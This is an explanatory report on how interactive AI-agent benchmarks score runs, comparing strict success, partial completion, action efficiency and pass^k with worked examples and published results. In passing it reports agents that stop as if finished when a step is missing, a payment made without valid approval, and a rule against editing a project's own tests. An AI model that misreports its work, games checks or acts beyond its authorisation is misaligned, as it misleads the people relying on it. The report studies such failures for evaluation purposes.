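# Accuracy, completion rate and action efficiency in interactive AI benchmarks: why they disagree and which should be the headline score

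## What an interactive benchmark records and how it is scored

An interactive benchmark tests an AI system by having it act step by step in an environment, such as a game, a website, a phone app or a simulated office, and scoring the run. The system is usually a language model together with the software that lets it take actions, a combination called an agent. Many older benchmarks ask a model a question and compare its answer with a key. In an interactive benchmark, the agent's early actions change what it sees and can do later, so besides a final answer, the benchmark can measure whether the agent finished the task, how much of the task it finished and how many actions it used.

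Most benchmarks publish several such measurements and rank systems by one of them, the headline score. The choice matters because different models can come first on different measurements. Designers have to decide which measurement to use as the headline score and for what purpose, and readers of a ranking need to know what the designers chose.

### The parts of an episode

An episode is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the starting state until the agent stops or runs out of budget. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of office work that agents do by typing commands. One of its tasks shows all the parts of an episode.

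The starting state is a workspace with a half-prepared product release. It contains a to-do item, a calendar entry and some draft notes, but lacks a handoff file and a recap email. The agent's instruction is to supply the missing pieces and leave the rest alone. Its allowed actions are commands, issued one at a time. The environment executes each command and returns an observation, which consists of the command's output and whatever the new state makes visible. The budget is 25 commands. Under the stopping rule, the episode ends when the agent declares that it is done or the budget runs out. A checker program then tests whether the old to-do item and calendar entry are still there, the workspace is free of duplicates, the handoff file exists and the email was sent.

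Other benchmarks define the same parts differently. In *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), the agent controls a simulated robot, and one step is a short sequence of robot movements. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), the agent works with customer-management software and talks to a simulated user. It sees the conversation and the results of its tool calls, but not the underlying database or the list of checks. In *DetourBench* (2026), the agent searches through linked records for the evidence that a decision requires. An episode ends when the agent succeeds, makes an irreversible wrong decision, reaches its action limit, reaches its model-turn limit, or makes a final submission.

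Budgets limit the scores an agent can obtain. *DetourBench* allows one and a half times the length of the shortest solution, so a task whose shortest solution takes 12 actions has a budget of 18. An agent that solves this task has used at most 50% more actions than necessary, even if it is usually inefficient. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese phone apps, allows three times the number of steps a person needs. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated phone apps, allows 50 steps for every task, long or short.

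The checker normally examines the state of the environment, not what the agent claims. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight booking. The agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Some checkers also require the episode to end in a certain way. In *MobileBench-OL*, the agent must declare that it has finished. An agent that meets every other condition but keeps tapping until the budget runs out fails the task.

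### Four scores from one log

The benchmark software keeps a log of each episode. Lai and colleagues store every command, its output, its exit code (a number that shows whether the command ran without error) and the changes it made. *MedImageOSWorld* (2026), which simulates the console of a medical scanner, also records whether the console executed or rejected the action at each step. Four facts about an episode are enough to score it: how many actions the agent took, which of them changed the environment, how many of the task's requirements the result meets, and whether it meets all of them.

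The strict success rate uses only the last of these facts:

strict success rate = episodes that meet every requirement ÷ all episodes

An agent that does everything in the product-release task except send the email gets no credit for it.

The completion rate gives partial credit:

completion rate = average over all episodes of (requirements met ÷ requirements in the task)

If the four checks in the product-release task carried equal weight, the agent that forgot the email would score 75%. An agent that quit at once would score 50%, because the old entries would still be in place and there would be no duplicates. Partial credit therefore depends heavily on which requirements the designers list. Designers can also weight the requirements, as Lai and colleagues do, or link them. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of website tasks, a requirement counts as failed if another requirement it depends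 on has failed.

The order of averaging also affects the completion rate. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), which covers long tasks for agents with a simulated body, computes the share of subgoals completed in each episode and then averages the shares, so every episode counts equally. Suppose an agent finishes a task with two subgoals and achieves nothing on a task with ten. Its completion rate is 50% by this method. Pooling the subgoals would give two out of twelve, or 17%.

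Strict success and completion often come from the same task scores. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports completion as "Partial" and strict success as "Binary" on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks. Each task has a score from 0 to 1. "Partial" is the average of these scores, and "Binary" is the share of tasks that score exactly 1. The completion rate therefore can't be lower than the strict success rate on the same scores, and the gap between them is the partial credit given to failed episodes.

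"Action efficiency" has two main senses, and they have little to do with each other. One is the state-change share:

state-change share = actions that alter the environment ÷ all actions

Walking into a wall lowers this share, but opening the wrong door does not. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a somewhat stricter version for video games, the "meaningful step ratio". An action counts if it changes the reward or the visible game grid, but moves that cancel each other within four steps, such as left and then right, do not count. The result also depends on what the designers treat as part of the environment. On the scanner console of *MedImageOSWorld*, adjusting an image's contrast changes the display but not the scan itself, so a designer could reasonably count that action or leave it out.

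The other sense is path efficiency, which compares the agent's route with a reference:

path efficiency = reference length ÷ actions the agent used

The reference length is the number of actions in an optimal solution, an expert's solution or typical human play. *DetourBench* finds the optimum by exhaustive search, trying every route of one action, then every route of two, and so on until one reaches the goal. No agent can use fewer actions than the optimum, so path efficiency there never exceeds 1. Feng and colleagues use the number of steps that a human annotator needed, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar games, uses people's first attempts. An agent can use fewer actions than a person, and path efficiency then rises above 1 unless the designers cap it.

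A failed episode has no complete route to compare with the reference, so many benchmarks report success-only efficiency, which is path efficiency averaged over solved episodes alone. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), whose steps are physical actions such as walking, opening and grabbing, warns that the ratio of reference length to the agent's length must be computed for each task before averaging. Dividing the average reference length of one set of tasks by an agent's average on another set is invalid, because two agents rarely solve the same tasks. Other benchmarks combine success and efficiency in a joint score, which gives failed tasks zero.

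Benchmarks also differ in what they count as an action. *DetourBench* counts invalid and duplicate requests. *InteractiveWorld* counts refused actions but not speech or tidying up after the task is complete. Feng and colleagues count only valid actions. The same agent would therefore look worse under *DetourBench*'s rules than under theirs if it often clicked on things that do not respond.

### The same names for different quantities

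Readers who compare papers by metric name will often compare different things. Feng and colleagues use "accuracy" for what this report calls the strict success rate, and Lai and colleagues call it "strict full-pass accuracy". *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which tests agents that operate a desktop computer and can call software tools, calls its measure of completed tasks "task accuracy". None of these metrics measures accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of individual actions that were right.

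"Success rate" is usually strict, but not always. According to *See, Think, Act* (2025), the success rate on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, gives a task 0.5 if half of its subtasks succeed, which makes it a completion rate. Conversely, a player's "completion percentage" in *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) is strict, because it is the number of levels finished divided by the number attempted, with no credit for a nearly finished level. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) defines "task completion" as the share of requirements met, but some of its tasks have a checker that only judges the task as a whole. On those tasks, every requirement gets the same verdict, so the measure is the same as strict success.

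The term "completion rate" can mislead because papers calculate it differently. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) uses a definition close to the one above, the fraction of required transitions (necessary moves from one screen or state to the next) that the agent completed. *See-Control* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot arm operates a real smartphone, instead divides the number of steps the agent completed correctly by the number a person needs. It also appears to average this rate over only the tasks the agent failed. On the simplest group of standard tasks, the agent solved 11 of 13, yet the reported completion rate is 0.333. Counting each solved task as 1 would give about 0.90, and the rate could not fall below about 0.85 even if the agent had completed no steps correctly in the two failed tasks. The paper's breakdown by type of app supports this reading, since it gives no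 completion rate where the agent solved every task.

The most inconsistent measure is probably "step efficiency", which three papers calculate in three different ways. Zhao and colleagues divide the human's steps by the agent's, so higher is better. *Mobile-Bench-v2* (2025) divides the agent's steps by the minimum, so lower is better. Li and colleagues divide the average number of steps in winning runs by the longest run on that level, then subtract the result from 1. If an agent wins in 12 steps, the human and minimum step counts are both 8, and the longest run took 24, the agent's step efficiency is 0.67, 1.5 or 0.5, respectively.

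Converting an average of one of these ratios into its inverse requires the figures for individual tasks, because the inverse of an average usually differs from the average of the inverses. This affects comparisons with Feng and colleagues, who report "action overhead", the agent's steps divided by the human steps on solved tasks, and with *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which uses the same kind of ratio for web agents. Suppose an agent solves two tasks, each with a reference length of 8, one in 8 actions and the other in 24. The overheads are 1 and 3, which average 2, and inverting that average gives an efficiency of 0.5. The path efficiencies are 1 and 0.33, which average 0.67.

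### An example with three agents

An invented benchmark illustrates the disagreement. It has ten tasks, each with four subgoals and a reference length of 8 actions, and each agent attempts every task once.

Agent A solves five tasks, using 16 actions on each, and reaches no subgoals on the other five. Its strict success rate is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. It reaches 20 of the 40 subgoals, so its completion rate is also 50%. On the tasks it solves, its path efficiency is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.50.

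Agent B solves three tasks in 12 actions each and reaches three of the four subgoals on each of the remaining seven. Its strict success rate is 30%. Its completion rate is (3 × 1 + 7 × 0.75) ÷ 10, or 82.5%, and its success-only efficiency is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67.

Agent C solves one task in 8 actions and reaches one subgoal on each of the other nine. Its strict success rate is 10%, its completion rate is (1 + 9 × 0.25) ÷ 10 = 32.5%, and its success-only efficiency is 1.00.

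The state-change share cannot be calculated from these figures because it depends on what each action did. We assume it is 70% for Agent A, 80% for Agent B and 100% for Agent C.

| Agent | Strict success rate | Completion rate | Success-only efficiency | State-change share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **50%** | 50% | 0.50 | 70% |
| B | 30% | **82.5%** | 0.67 | 80% |
| C | 10% | 32.5% | **1.00** | **100%** |

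Agent A leads on strict success, Agent B on completion and Agent C on both kinds of action efficiency. Real models also lead on different measures. Lai and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict success rate on their benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex earned the most partial credit.

The best agent depends on what the user wants. A company that needs finished tasks and has nobody to repair unfinished ones has good reason to choose Agent A. A person who is happy to do the last quarter of a job by hand may get more out of Agent B, if the missing quarter is easy to find and fix. Agent C wastes no actions, but it would leave either user with nine out of ten tasks unfinished.

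## Why full success and partial completion rank models differently

In the invented benchmark, Agent B has a higher completion rate than Agent A because its partial credit on seven unfinished tasks outweighs the two extra tasks that Agent A solved. Whether real models also switch ranks depends on how the designers score unfinished work and how far each model gets in the episodes it fails.

### How designers score unfinished work

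The simplest completion scores count equally weighted parts of a task, and the choice of part can reverse a ranking of models. A game benchmark can count the levels an agent clears. An office benchmark can define intermediate results as checkpoints, such as a finished title slide, and count how many the agent reaches.

Benchmarks of professional work often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 programming tasks written by engineers, each with its own rubric. The weights in each rubric add up to 1, and the score is the sum of the weights for the criteria the agent meets. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, sets a weight for each category, then divides it among that category's criteria. Without such a rule, designers who split one requirement into five checks of equal weight would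 make it count five times as much, perhaps without meaning to. *DeliverBench* (2026), which covers multi-stage professional projects, also has criteria with negative weights, which subtract credit for specified mistakes.

In an environment with simple, known rules, designers can measure the distance left to the goal and need no list of parts. Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, built mazes with keys, locked doors, switches and gates. A search program finds the smallest number of actions that leads to the goal from any state, which gives a progress score:

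progress = 1 − (actions still needed at the end ÷ actions needed at the start)

An agent that starts 40 actions from the goal and stops 10 actions away has made 75% progress. An agent that ends farther away than it started gets a negative score.

The unit of distance also matters. Suppose an agent walks to a tile next to the goal, but a locked door stands in between and the key is back near the start. The agent is only a tile away, but it may need more actions to reach the goal than when it began, because it has to walk back for the key. Guruprasad and colleagues report the score in actions for this reason. Picking up the right key also lowers the number of actions still needed, so the agent gets credit for that step even though nobody listed it as a subgoal.

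With most of these scores, an agent can make up for one missing part by doing well on the others. To prevent this, some designers make certain items mandatory. Vrdoljak and colleagues use two kinds of mandatory item. Failing a "blocker" caps the score below full credit, for example at 0.60, and failing a "gate", such as the rule against editing the project's own tests, sets the score to zero. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge work, an agent that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero, while one that passes all of them and nothing else scores 0.40. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) arranges the criteria for web-browsing tasks in a tree. A failed critical criterion sets the branch above it to zero, and if that branch is also critical, the zero passes to the next level, sometimes as far as the whole task.

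Mandatory items affect scores much more in some benchmarks than in others. In the programming benchmark, blockers capped the scores of 7.8% of 3,495 episodes and gates set 2.3% to zero. Removing both rules would not change the ranking of the seven models. In the banking benchmark described below, mandatory items set the scores of about half of all episodes to zero.

### How the unit changes the weights

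*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) scores the same episodes in four ways. Its benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject on the live web and then produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google's office software. Each task has an average of 5.9 checkpoints and 24.6 steps, with several steps in each checkpoint. A program checks the steps, partly by fixed rules and partly with a language model as judge.

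The strictest of the four metrics is the strict success rate. The other three give partial credit, and the authors order them from stricter to looser:

average successful checkpoints = checkpoints with every step correct ÷ checkpoints in the task

average checkpoint fraction = average over checkpoints of (correct steps ÷ steps in the checkpoint)

step fraction = correct steps in the task ÷ all steps in the task

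One KNOWS task asks for a slide deck on the history of video games for a school class. Its four checkpoints are the title slide (6 steps), the content slides (8), the summary slide (4) and the pictures (4). Suppose Agent D gets 6, 2, 4 and 3 steps right on these checkpoints, in that order, and Agent E gets 5, 7, 3 and 3.

| Metric | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Strict success | 0% | 0% |
| Average successful checkpoints | **50%** | 0% |
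| Average checkpoint fraction | 75% | **80%** |
| Step fraction | 68% | **82%** |

Agent D leads if only finished checkpoints count, because it finished two and Agent E finished none. Agent E leads on the other two metrics because it came close to finishing every checkpoint.

Those two metrics also weight the steps differently. Under the average checkpoint fraction, each checkpoint counts for a quarter of the task, so a step on the summary slide counts for 6.3% and a step on the content slides for 3.1%. Under the step fraction, every step counts for 4.5%. If the designers had divided the content slides into 16 steps instead of 8, the slides' share of the task would stay at a quarter under the average checkpoint fraction but rise from 36% to 53% under the step fraction.

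The step fraction is therefore not always the most generous metric. All seven systems that Gill and colleagues tested scored lower on step fraction than on average checkpoint fraction over the whole benchmark, presumably because checkpoints with many steps are harder. The results also include a small reversal like the one between Agents D and E. GPT-5.5, given a text description of each web page, finished 20.6% of checkpoints, while Claude Opus 4.7, given text and screenshots, finished 16.7%. But Claude was slightly ahead on average checkpoint fraction (42.5% to 41.9%) and on step fraction (39.1% to 38.0%).

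### When a lower success rate gives a higher completion rate

The relation between strict success and completion is simple to derive. Let S be the strict success rate, M the completion rate, and f the mean progress in failed episodes. Out of N episodes, S × N succeed and score 1 each. The other (1 − S) × N fail and score f on average. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives:

M = S + (1 − S)f

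This holds for any completion score that gives a solved episode exactly 1. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives a form that is easier to use:

1 − M = (1 − S)(1 − f)

The shortfall in completion is the share of episodes that fail, multiplied by the average amount missing from them. Suppose Model 1 has the higher strict success rate. Model 2 still has the higher completion rate if its shortfall is smaller:

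(1 − S₂)(1 − f₂) < (1 − S₁)(1 − f₁)

Agent A solves half its tasks and makes no progress on the rest, so its shortfall is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and its completion rate is 50%. Agent B fails 70% of its tasks but reaches three of the four subgoals in each failed task, so its shortfall is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 and its completion rate is 82.5%. Both completion rates match the earlier table. Agent B has the higher completion rate whenever f, the average fraction of subgoals it reaches in failed tasks, exceeds 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. Here f is 0.75. If Agent B reached only one of the four subgoals in each failed task, its completion rate would be 47.5%, and Agent A would lead on both full success and completion rate.

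The two rankings can differ more on hard benchmarks because f has more weight in the formula when agents fail more often. When agents solve 2% of tasks, f has 98% of the weight in M, so a ranking by completion depends almost entirely on failed episodes. When agents solve 95%, even a large difference in f changes the completion rate by less than five percentage points.

The reversal on Lai and colleagues' command-line benchmark is of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 has a strict success rate of 45.3% and a partial-credit score of 0.787. GPT-5.3-Codex ranks fourth of seven on strict success, with 40.6%, but has a higher partial-credit score of 0.824. If every full pass scored 1, the formula gives mean progress in failed episodes of about 0.61 for Claude and 0.70 for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex needed a mean above about 0.64 to overtake Claude on partial credit.

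Many of these failures are near misses. In one group of tasks, the agent has to retire a wrong entry in the workspace and create a correct one. Agents often did only one of these steps and stopped as if they had done both. No model fully passed more than about 17% of these tasks. On the wider group of tasks that involve repairing a faulty workspace, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.3-Codex have nearly identical partial-credit scores of about 0.676, but o3 fully passed 33.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 13.0%.

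Lai and colleagues use partial scores to separate failures in which the agent misunderstood the task early on from those in which it omitted one last step. But an agent that stops because it wrongly believes it has finished can score as high as one that runs out of steps just before the end, even though a user would have more trouble noticing the first failure. The paper reports no confidence intervals, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain.

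Xu and colleagues found a larger gap between the two measures on 198 web tasks. Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, had a completion rate of 48.0% and fully solved 6.0% of tasks. The agent Manus had a completion rate of 23.0% and fully solved 8.0%. On the tasks they didn't fully solve, Comet therefore completed about 45% on average and Manus about 16%. The difference in fully solved tasks is about four tasks and could easily be chance, but the difference in completion rate is too large for that. Graduate students who did the same tasks had a completion rate of 35.0%, lower than Comet's, but fully solved more tasks (10.0%). Xu and colleagues suggest that Comet got the intermediate results right but failed to combine them into a final answer that met every requirement.

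### Four models in a simulated bank

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) compares partial credit, full success and consistency across repeated attempts at 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In the 25 single-turn tasks, the agent receives one assignment, such as dividing a partnership's assets among the partners. In the 25 multi-turn tasks, it also deals with a simulated manager, who supplies information, approves or refuses payments and changes instructions. Four models attempted every task eight times, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

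Rupawalla calls the completion rate "mean reward" and a strictly successful episode a "full pass". On single-turn tasks, the reward is the weighted share of rubric criteria that the agent met. On multi-turn tasks, half of the reward comes from the rubric and half from automatic checks of the bank's records. In both settings, failing any mandatory requirement sets the reward to zero. Every single-turn task has two such requirements, making the right main decision and completing the required actions. Together they carry 50–60% of the weight.

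| Tasks | Model | Mean reward (95% interval) | Full passes | Episodes with zero / partial / full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | **0.638** (0.484–0.784) | **55.0%** | 71 / 19 / 110 |
| Single-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 (0.363–0.662) | 38.5% | 95 / 28 / 77 |
| Single-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 (0.282–0.596) | 42.0% | 112 / 4 / 84 |
| Single-turn | Grok 4.7 | 0.390 (0.284–0.495) | 34.0% | 121 / 11 / 68 |
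| Multi-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | **0.538** (0.391–0.682) | **44.0%** | 91 / 21 / 88 |
| Multi-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 (0.387–0.631) | 36.5% | 96 / 31 / 73 |
| Multi-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 (0.265–0.614) | 42.5% | 112 / 3 / 85 |
| Multi-turn | Grok 4.7 | 0.426 (0.340–0.508) | 36.5% | 114 / 13 / 73 |

On single-turn tasks, Opus has more full passes than Gemini (42.0% to 38.5%) but a lower mean reward (0.438 to 0.513), because it has far fewer partial rewards (counts in the last column). Partial rewards average about 0.9 for both models, since an episode that passes the mandatory requirements usually passes most of the others too. Opus has 84 full passes and only 4 partial rewards, for a total of about 88 points over 200 episodes. Gemini has 77 full passes, but its 28 partial rewards add almost 26 points and bring its total to about 103.

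Half of Gemini's partial rewards come from two tasks. In one, the agent updates the file on an equipment loan, including an existing review note. In seven of eight episodes, Gemini dropped the note's statement that supporting documents were already attached. The rubric gives 7% of the weight to handling the records properly, so each of these episodes scored 0.93 and counted as a failure under the strict rule. Opus failed a mandatory requirement on the same task in seven of eight episodes and scored zero each time. A bank that can easily restore a line in a note would prefer Gemini's failures to Opus's, but both count equally as failures in the full-pass rate.

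The mandatory requirements also keep some partial progress out of the completion rate. In 173 single-turn episodes, the agent made the right main decision but scored zero because it did not complete the required actions. Without mandatory items, the decision alone would have earned at least 35% of the credit. As designers make more of the weight mandatory, the completion rate moves closer to the strict success rate, and the two would be equal if every requirement were mandatory. Mean progress in failed episodes therefore reflects less of the agent's correct work here than in the earlier examples. For Opus on single-turn tasks, it is only 0.03 because 112 of its 116 failures scored zero.

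Some of those zeros result from small differences. In one multi-turn task, the agent has to pay off a truck loan with the manager's approval. In five episodes, Sol paid the correct sum, $33,953.34, but had obtained approval for $33,973.81, so it scored zero for acting without valid permission. A bank that requires approval of exact amounts has reason to treat the payment as unauthorized, even though the difference is only about $20.

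### Consistency as a third ranking

A full-pass rate of about 43% can describe a model that always solves the same 43% of tasks. It can also describe a model that has a 43% chance on every task. These models are very different to work with, and pass^k separates them. It estimates the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is:

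pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k of the n attempts)

The benchmark's pass^k is the average of its per-task values. An agent that succeeds in four of eight attempts at a task has 6 pairs of successes among 28 pairs of attempts, so its pass^2 on that task is 21%. Its pass^8 is zero because not all eight attempts succeeded. Pass^1 is the ordinary strict success rate. Pass@k, by contrast, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rewards luck as well as consistency. Using pass^k to predict the results of new attempts assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that the agent and its settings stay the same.

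Rupawalla's multi-turn results change order as k rises:

| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | **44.0%** | 29.6% | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | **36.3%** | **28.6%** | **20.0%** |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 20.3% | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Sol is third on mean reward, second on full passes and first on pass^8. It tends to solve a task either every time or never. It passed five tasks in all eight episodes and failed eleven in all eight. Those failures usually earned a reward of zero, which explains its low mean reward. Grok, by contrast, passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once, more than any other model, but passed none in all eight episodes.

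Vrdoljak and colleagues found a similar split at the top of their programming benchmark, where each model attempted every task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher average score than GPT-6 Astra (67.3% to 63.7%) and earned full credit in slightly more episodes (26.6% to 23.4%). It also earned full credit at least once on more tasks (47 to 36), but GPT-6 Astra earned it in all five episodes on more tasks (15 to 9). A user who can run an agent several times and check the results would therefore do better with Claude, while one who gets a single attempt and can't check it has more reason to choose GPT-6 Astra.

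The banking results are too uncertain to establish most of these orderings. Rupawalla calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the 25 tasks in each setting, and the single-turn intervals for Gemini and Opus overlap almost completely. After correction for the number of comparisons, the data support only Sol's single-turn lead over Grok and Opus on mean reward, and over Grok on full passes. The multi-turn differences on both measures are all inconclusive. The counts explain why the measures disagree about these 1,600 episodes, but the models could rank differently on another set of banking tasks.

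The choice of judge also affected the completion ranking, which is based on mean reward. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the criteria that required judgment, and Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same episodes as a comparison. Both models were also contestants. They agreed on about 97% of verdicts, and Opus had the most multi-turn full passes under both judges. On mean reward, however, Opus led Gemini under Sol's grading (0.538 to 0.510) and trailed it under its own (0.566 to 0.571). The completion ranking was probably less stable because one changed verdict on a mandatory requirement can move an episode from zero to about 0.9 without making it a full pass.

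### The case against partial credit

The main objection to partial credit is that unfinished work can earn a high score and still be useless. KNOWS shows this most clearly. Its best agent, Comet, fully succeeded on 3 of 110 tasks (2.7%), all three of them documents. Comet's partial scores were 35.4% on average successful checkpoints, 64.7% on step fraction and 70.0% on average checkpoint fraction. A reader who saw only the 70.0% might conclude that Comet does most of the job.

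Gill and colleagues looked at the files and judged many of them unusable. One slide deck had a step fraction of 0.59 and an average checkpoint fraction of 0.54, but its layout was too messy to present. The scores were high partly because checks of images and element positions make up only about 14% of all steps in the benchmark, so an average file could fail every one of them and still have a step fraction of 86%. The deck's average successful checkpoints, 0.14, was a better guide to its value. Gill and colleagues do not say how many files were unusable, so we can't tell from their results what partial score a file needs to be worth having.

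*KWBench* argues that a financial model with the wrong discount rate (the rate for converting future income into today's money) does harm if someone relies on it, however well the rest is written. Giving it partial credit rewards fluent writing and hides the error. Similarly, in 15 episodes of the banking benchmark's partnership task, agents did most of the work correctly, valuing the assets and paying out the correct total of $40,000, but they gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little.

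Some benchmarks calculate partial credit but don't use it to rank models. *SQBench* (2026), which tests agents on production workflows, subtracts a penalty for risky actions from each task's completion score and uses the result only for diagnosis. Its main ranking counts tasks completed in full with no penalty. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, also computes a score with partial credit, but its leaderboard shows the strict pass rate. An agent that only partly meets a critical criterion fails the attempt.

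### The case for partial credit

Strict success barely distinguishes between models when almost every episode fails. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the example of a two-hour task with ten subtasks, where an agent that completes eight and an agent that completes one both score zero. The paper therefore uses the weighted share of completed subtasks as its main metric when pass^k is close to zero.

On Vrdoljak and colleagues' programming benchmark, the four weakest models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of episodes. Their average partial-credit scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, which put Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three but did not separate those three from one another. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged one point higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, well within the margin of error, although DeepSeek earned full credit three times as often (3.0% of episodes versus 1.0%).

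Strict success is also more sensitive to checker errors, because one wrong verdict is enough to fail a task. Gill and colleagues had an expert review 100 of their program's verdicts, and the expert agreed with 82 of them. They made sure that a reference file for each task passes every check, but the program can still reject an agent's file that is correct in a different way. Suppose a checker wrongly rejected 2% of correct steps, independently of one another. A perfect file with 25 steps would pass all of them only about 60% of the time, although on average 98% of its steps would pass.

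Xu and colleagues prefer the completion rate for a related reason. Their human participants usually failed because they overlooked one requirement in a long task, and rarely because they couldn't do a step. People fully solved only 10% of tasks, and the strict rate mainly measured whether they had missed a detail.

The maze study by Guruprasad and colleagues is the most extreme case. Together, the three models it tested on 50 mazes solved 6 of 150 episodes, and all three failed on 45 of the mazes. The strict success rate counts all 144 failed episodes as zero, so nearly all the information about them is in the progress score. Average progress was 0.287 on mazes that need at most 30 actions and 0.070 on those that need more than 60. On mazes that need at most 45 actions, the number of gates explained about a quarter of the variation in progress, while the length of the shortest route explained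 almost none.

Progress also showed that these failures, unlike many on the command-line benchmark, were not near misses. In half of the episodes, the agent never came within 47 actions of the goal, and only the six successful episodes ended within three actions of it.

The progress score was still a poor basis for ranking the models. Claude Opus 4.8 solved four mazes, and Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B solved one each, but ranking them by average progress reversed the order. Neither order is reliable with so few solved mazes. Guruprasad and colleagues say that their benchmark can be used to find the causes of failure but not to rank the models.

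## Why actions can change the state without bringing completion closer

The state-change share is calculated from individual actions, and any action that changes the environment counts, whether or not it helps. *ING-VP* (2024), which uses simple puzzle games to test models that can read images, reports this share alongside the two scores discussed so far. Its "accuracy" is the strict success rate, its "completion degree" measures how close the final state is to the solved one, and its "action efficiency" is the state-change share, calculated for each level and then averaged. Accuracy is rightly the main metric, because a model can score 100% on this kind of action efficiency without solving any puzzles.

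### Five tests for an action

An action can pass or fail each of five tests:

1. It is legal, meaning that the environment accepts it.
2. It changes the state of the environment.
3. It leads to a state that the agent has not been in before.
4. It reduces the remaining distance to the goal, counted in actions.
5. It leaves the task solvable without undoing or restarting.

An action can pass one test and fail the next. Pressing a button can be legal and have no effect. Walking back through a door changes the state but returns the agent to an earlier one, and a wrong turn leads to a new state that is farther from the goal. An action that reduces the true distance to the goal always leaves the task solvable. But agents and designers often judge distance by something visible, such as the number of pieces removed from a board, and an action can increase that number while making the task unsolvable.

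Existing metrics measure different properties of an action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of metrics, covers legality with a valid-action rate, the share of actions that are valid. *iVISPAR* (2025), a benchmark of spatial puzzles, distinguishes between moves that shorten the path to the goal, moves that lengthen it and invalid moves, which leave the board unchanged. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) reports how often an agent hits any working control on an appliance and, separately, how often it hits the right one.

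### An agent that flips a switch

Suppose an agent is in a room with a light switch, and its task is to leave through a door five steps away. It flips the switch 20 times, until its budget runs out.

| Test | Actions that pass |
|---|---|
| Legal | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Changes the state | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Reaches a new state | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Reduces the distance to the goal | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Leaves the task solvable | 20 of 20 (100%) |

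The agent has a state-change share of 100% and a completion rate of 0%. Every flip after the first restores an earlier state.

Counting the different states visited reveals this loop. *Defining AI Agents* calculates the loop rate as 1 minus the ratio of different states visited to actions taken, which here gives 1 − 2 ÷ 20, or 90%. But an agent that kept entering new rooms in a large building without getting closer to the exit would have a loop rate near zero.

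The share of actions that reduce the distance can mislead as well. If the agent takes one step toward the door and one step back, ten times over, half of its actions reduce the distance, yet it ends where it started. The net change in distance avoids this problem. Let d₀ be the distance at the start and dₜ the distance after t actions. Over T actions, the reductions add up to:

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_T₋₁ − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

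The intermediate distances cancel, so each step back offsets a step forward. Dividing the result by d₀ gives the progress score that Guruprasad and colleagues used for their mazes. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) applies the same idea to a moving window of recent steps. It identifies a loop when an agent's positions repeat in a cycle of at most three positions, the distance to the goal barely falls, and many steps return to recently visited cells.

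Real agents get stuck both with and without changing the state. *BrowserForge* (2026) sorted a web agent's runs by how they ended. In 29%, the agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same, which would lower its state-change share. In another 22%, it went back to earlier pages at least three times, and a further 20% ended with at least five scrolls in a row. Going back and scrolling usually change what is on the screen, so a score based on screen changes would credit the agent for most of these actions.

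Repetition alone does not prove that an agent is stuck. Feng and colleagues found at least three identical actions in a row in 1,690 of the runs that used up their budget, but they warn against reading this as a count of loops. Repeating an action can be correct if the screen changes in between, as when an agent presses "next" to page through a form.

### Useful actions that change nothing

An agent sometimes needs to look or wait. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) introduced AndroidDaily, a phone benchmark that accepts "wait" as the correct action on some screens. Waiting for a page to load doesn't change the environment, so it lowers the share of actions that change the state, while tapping a random menu instead would raise it.

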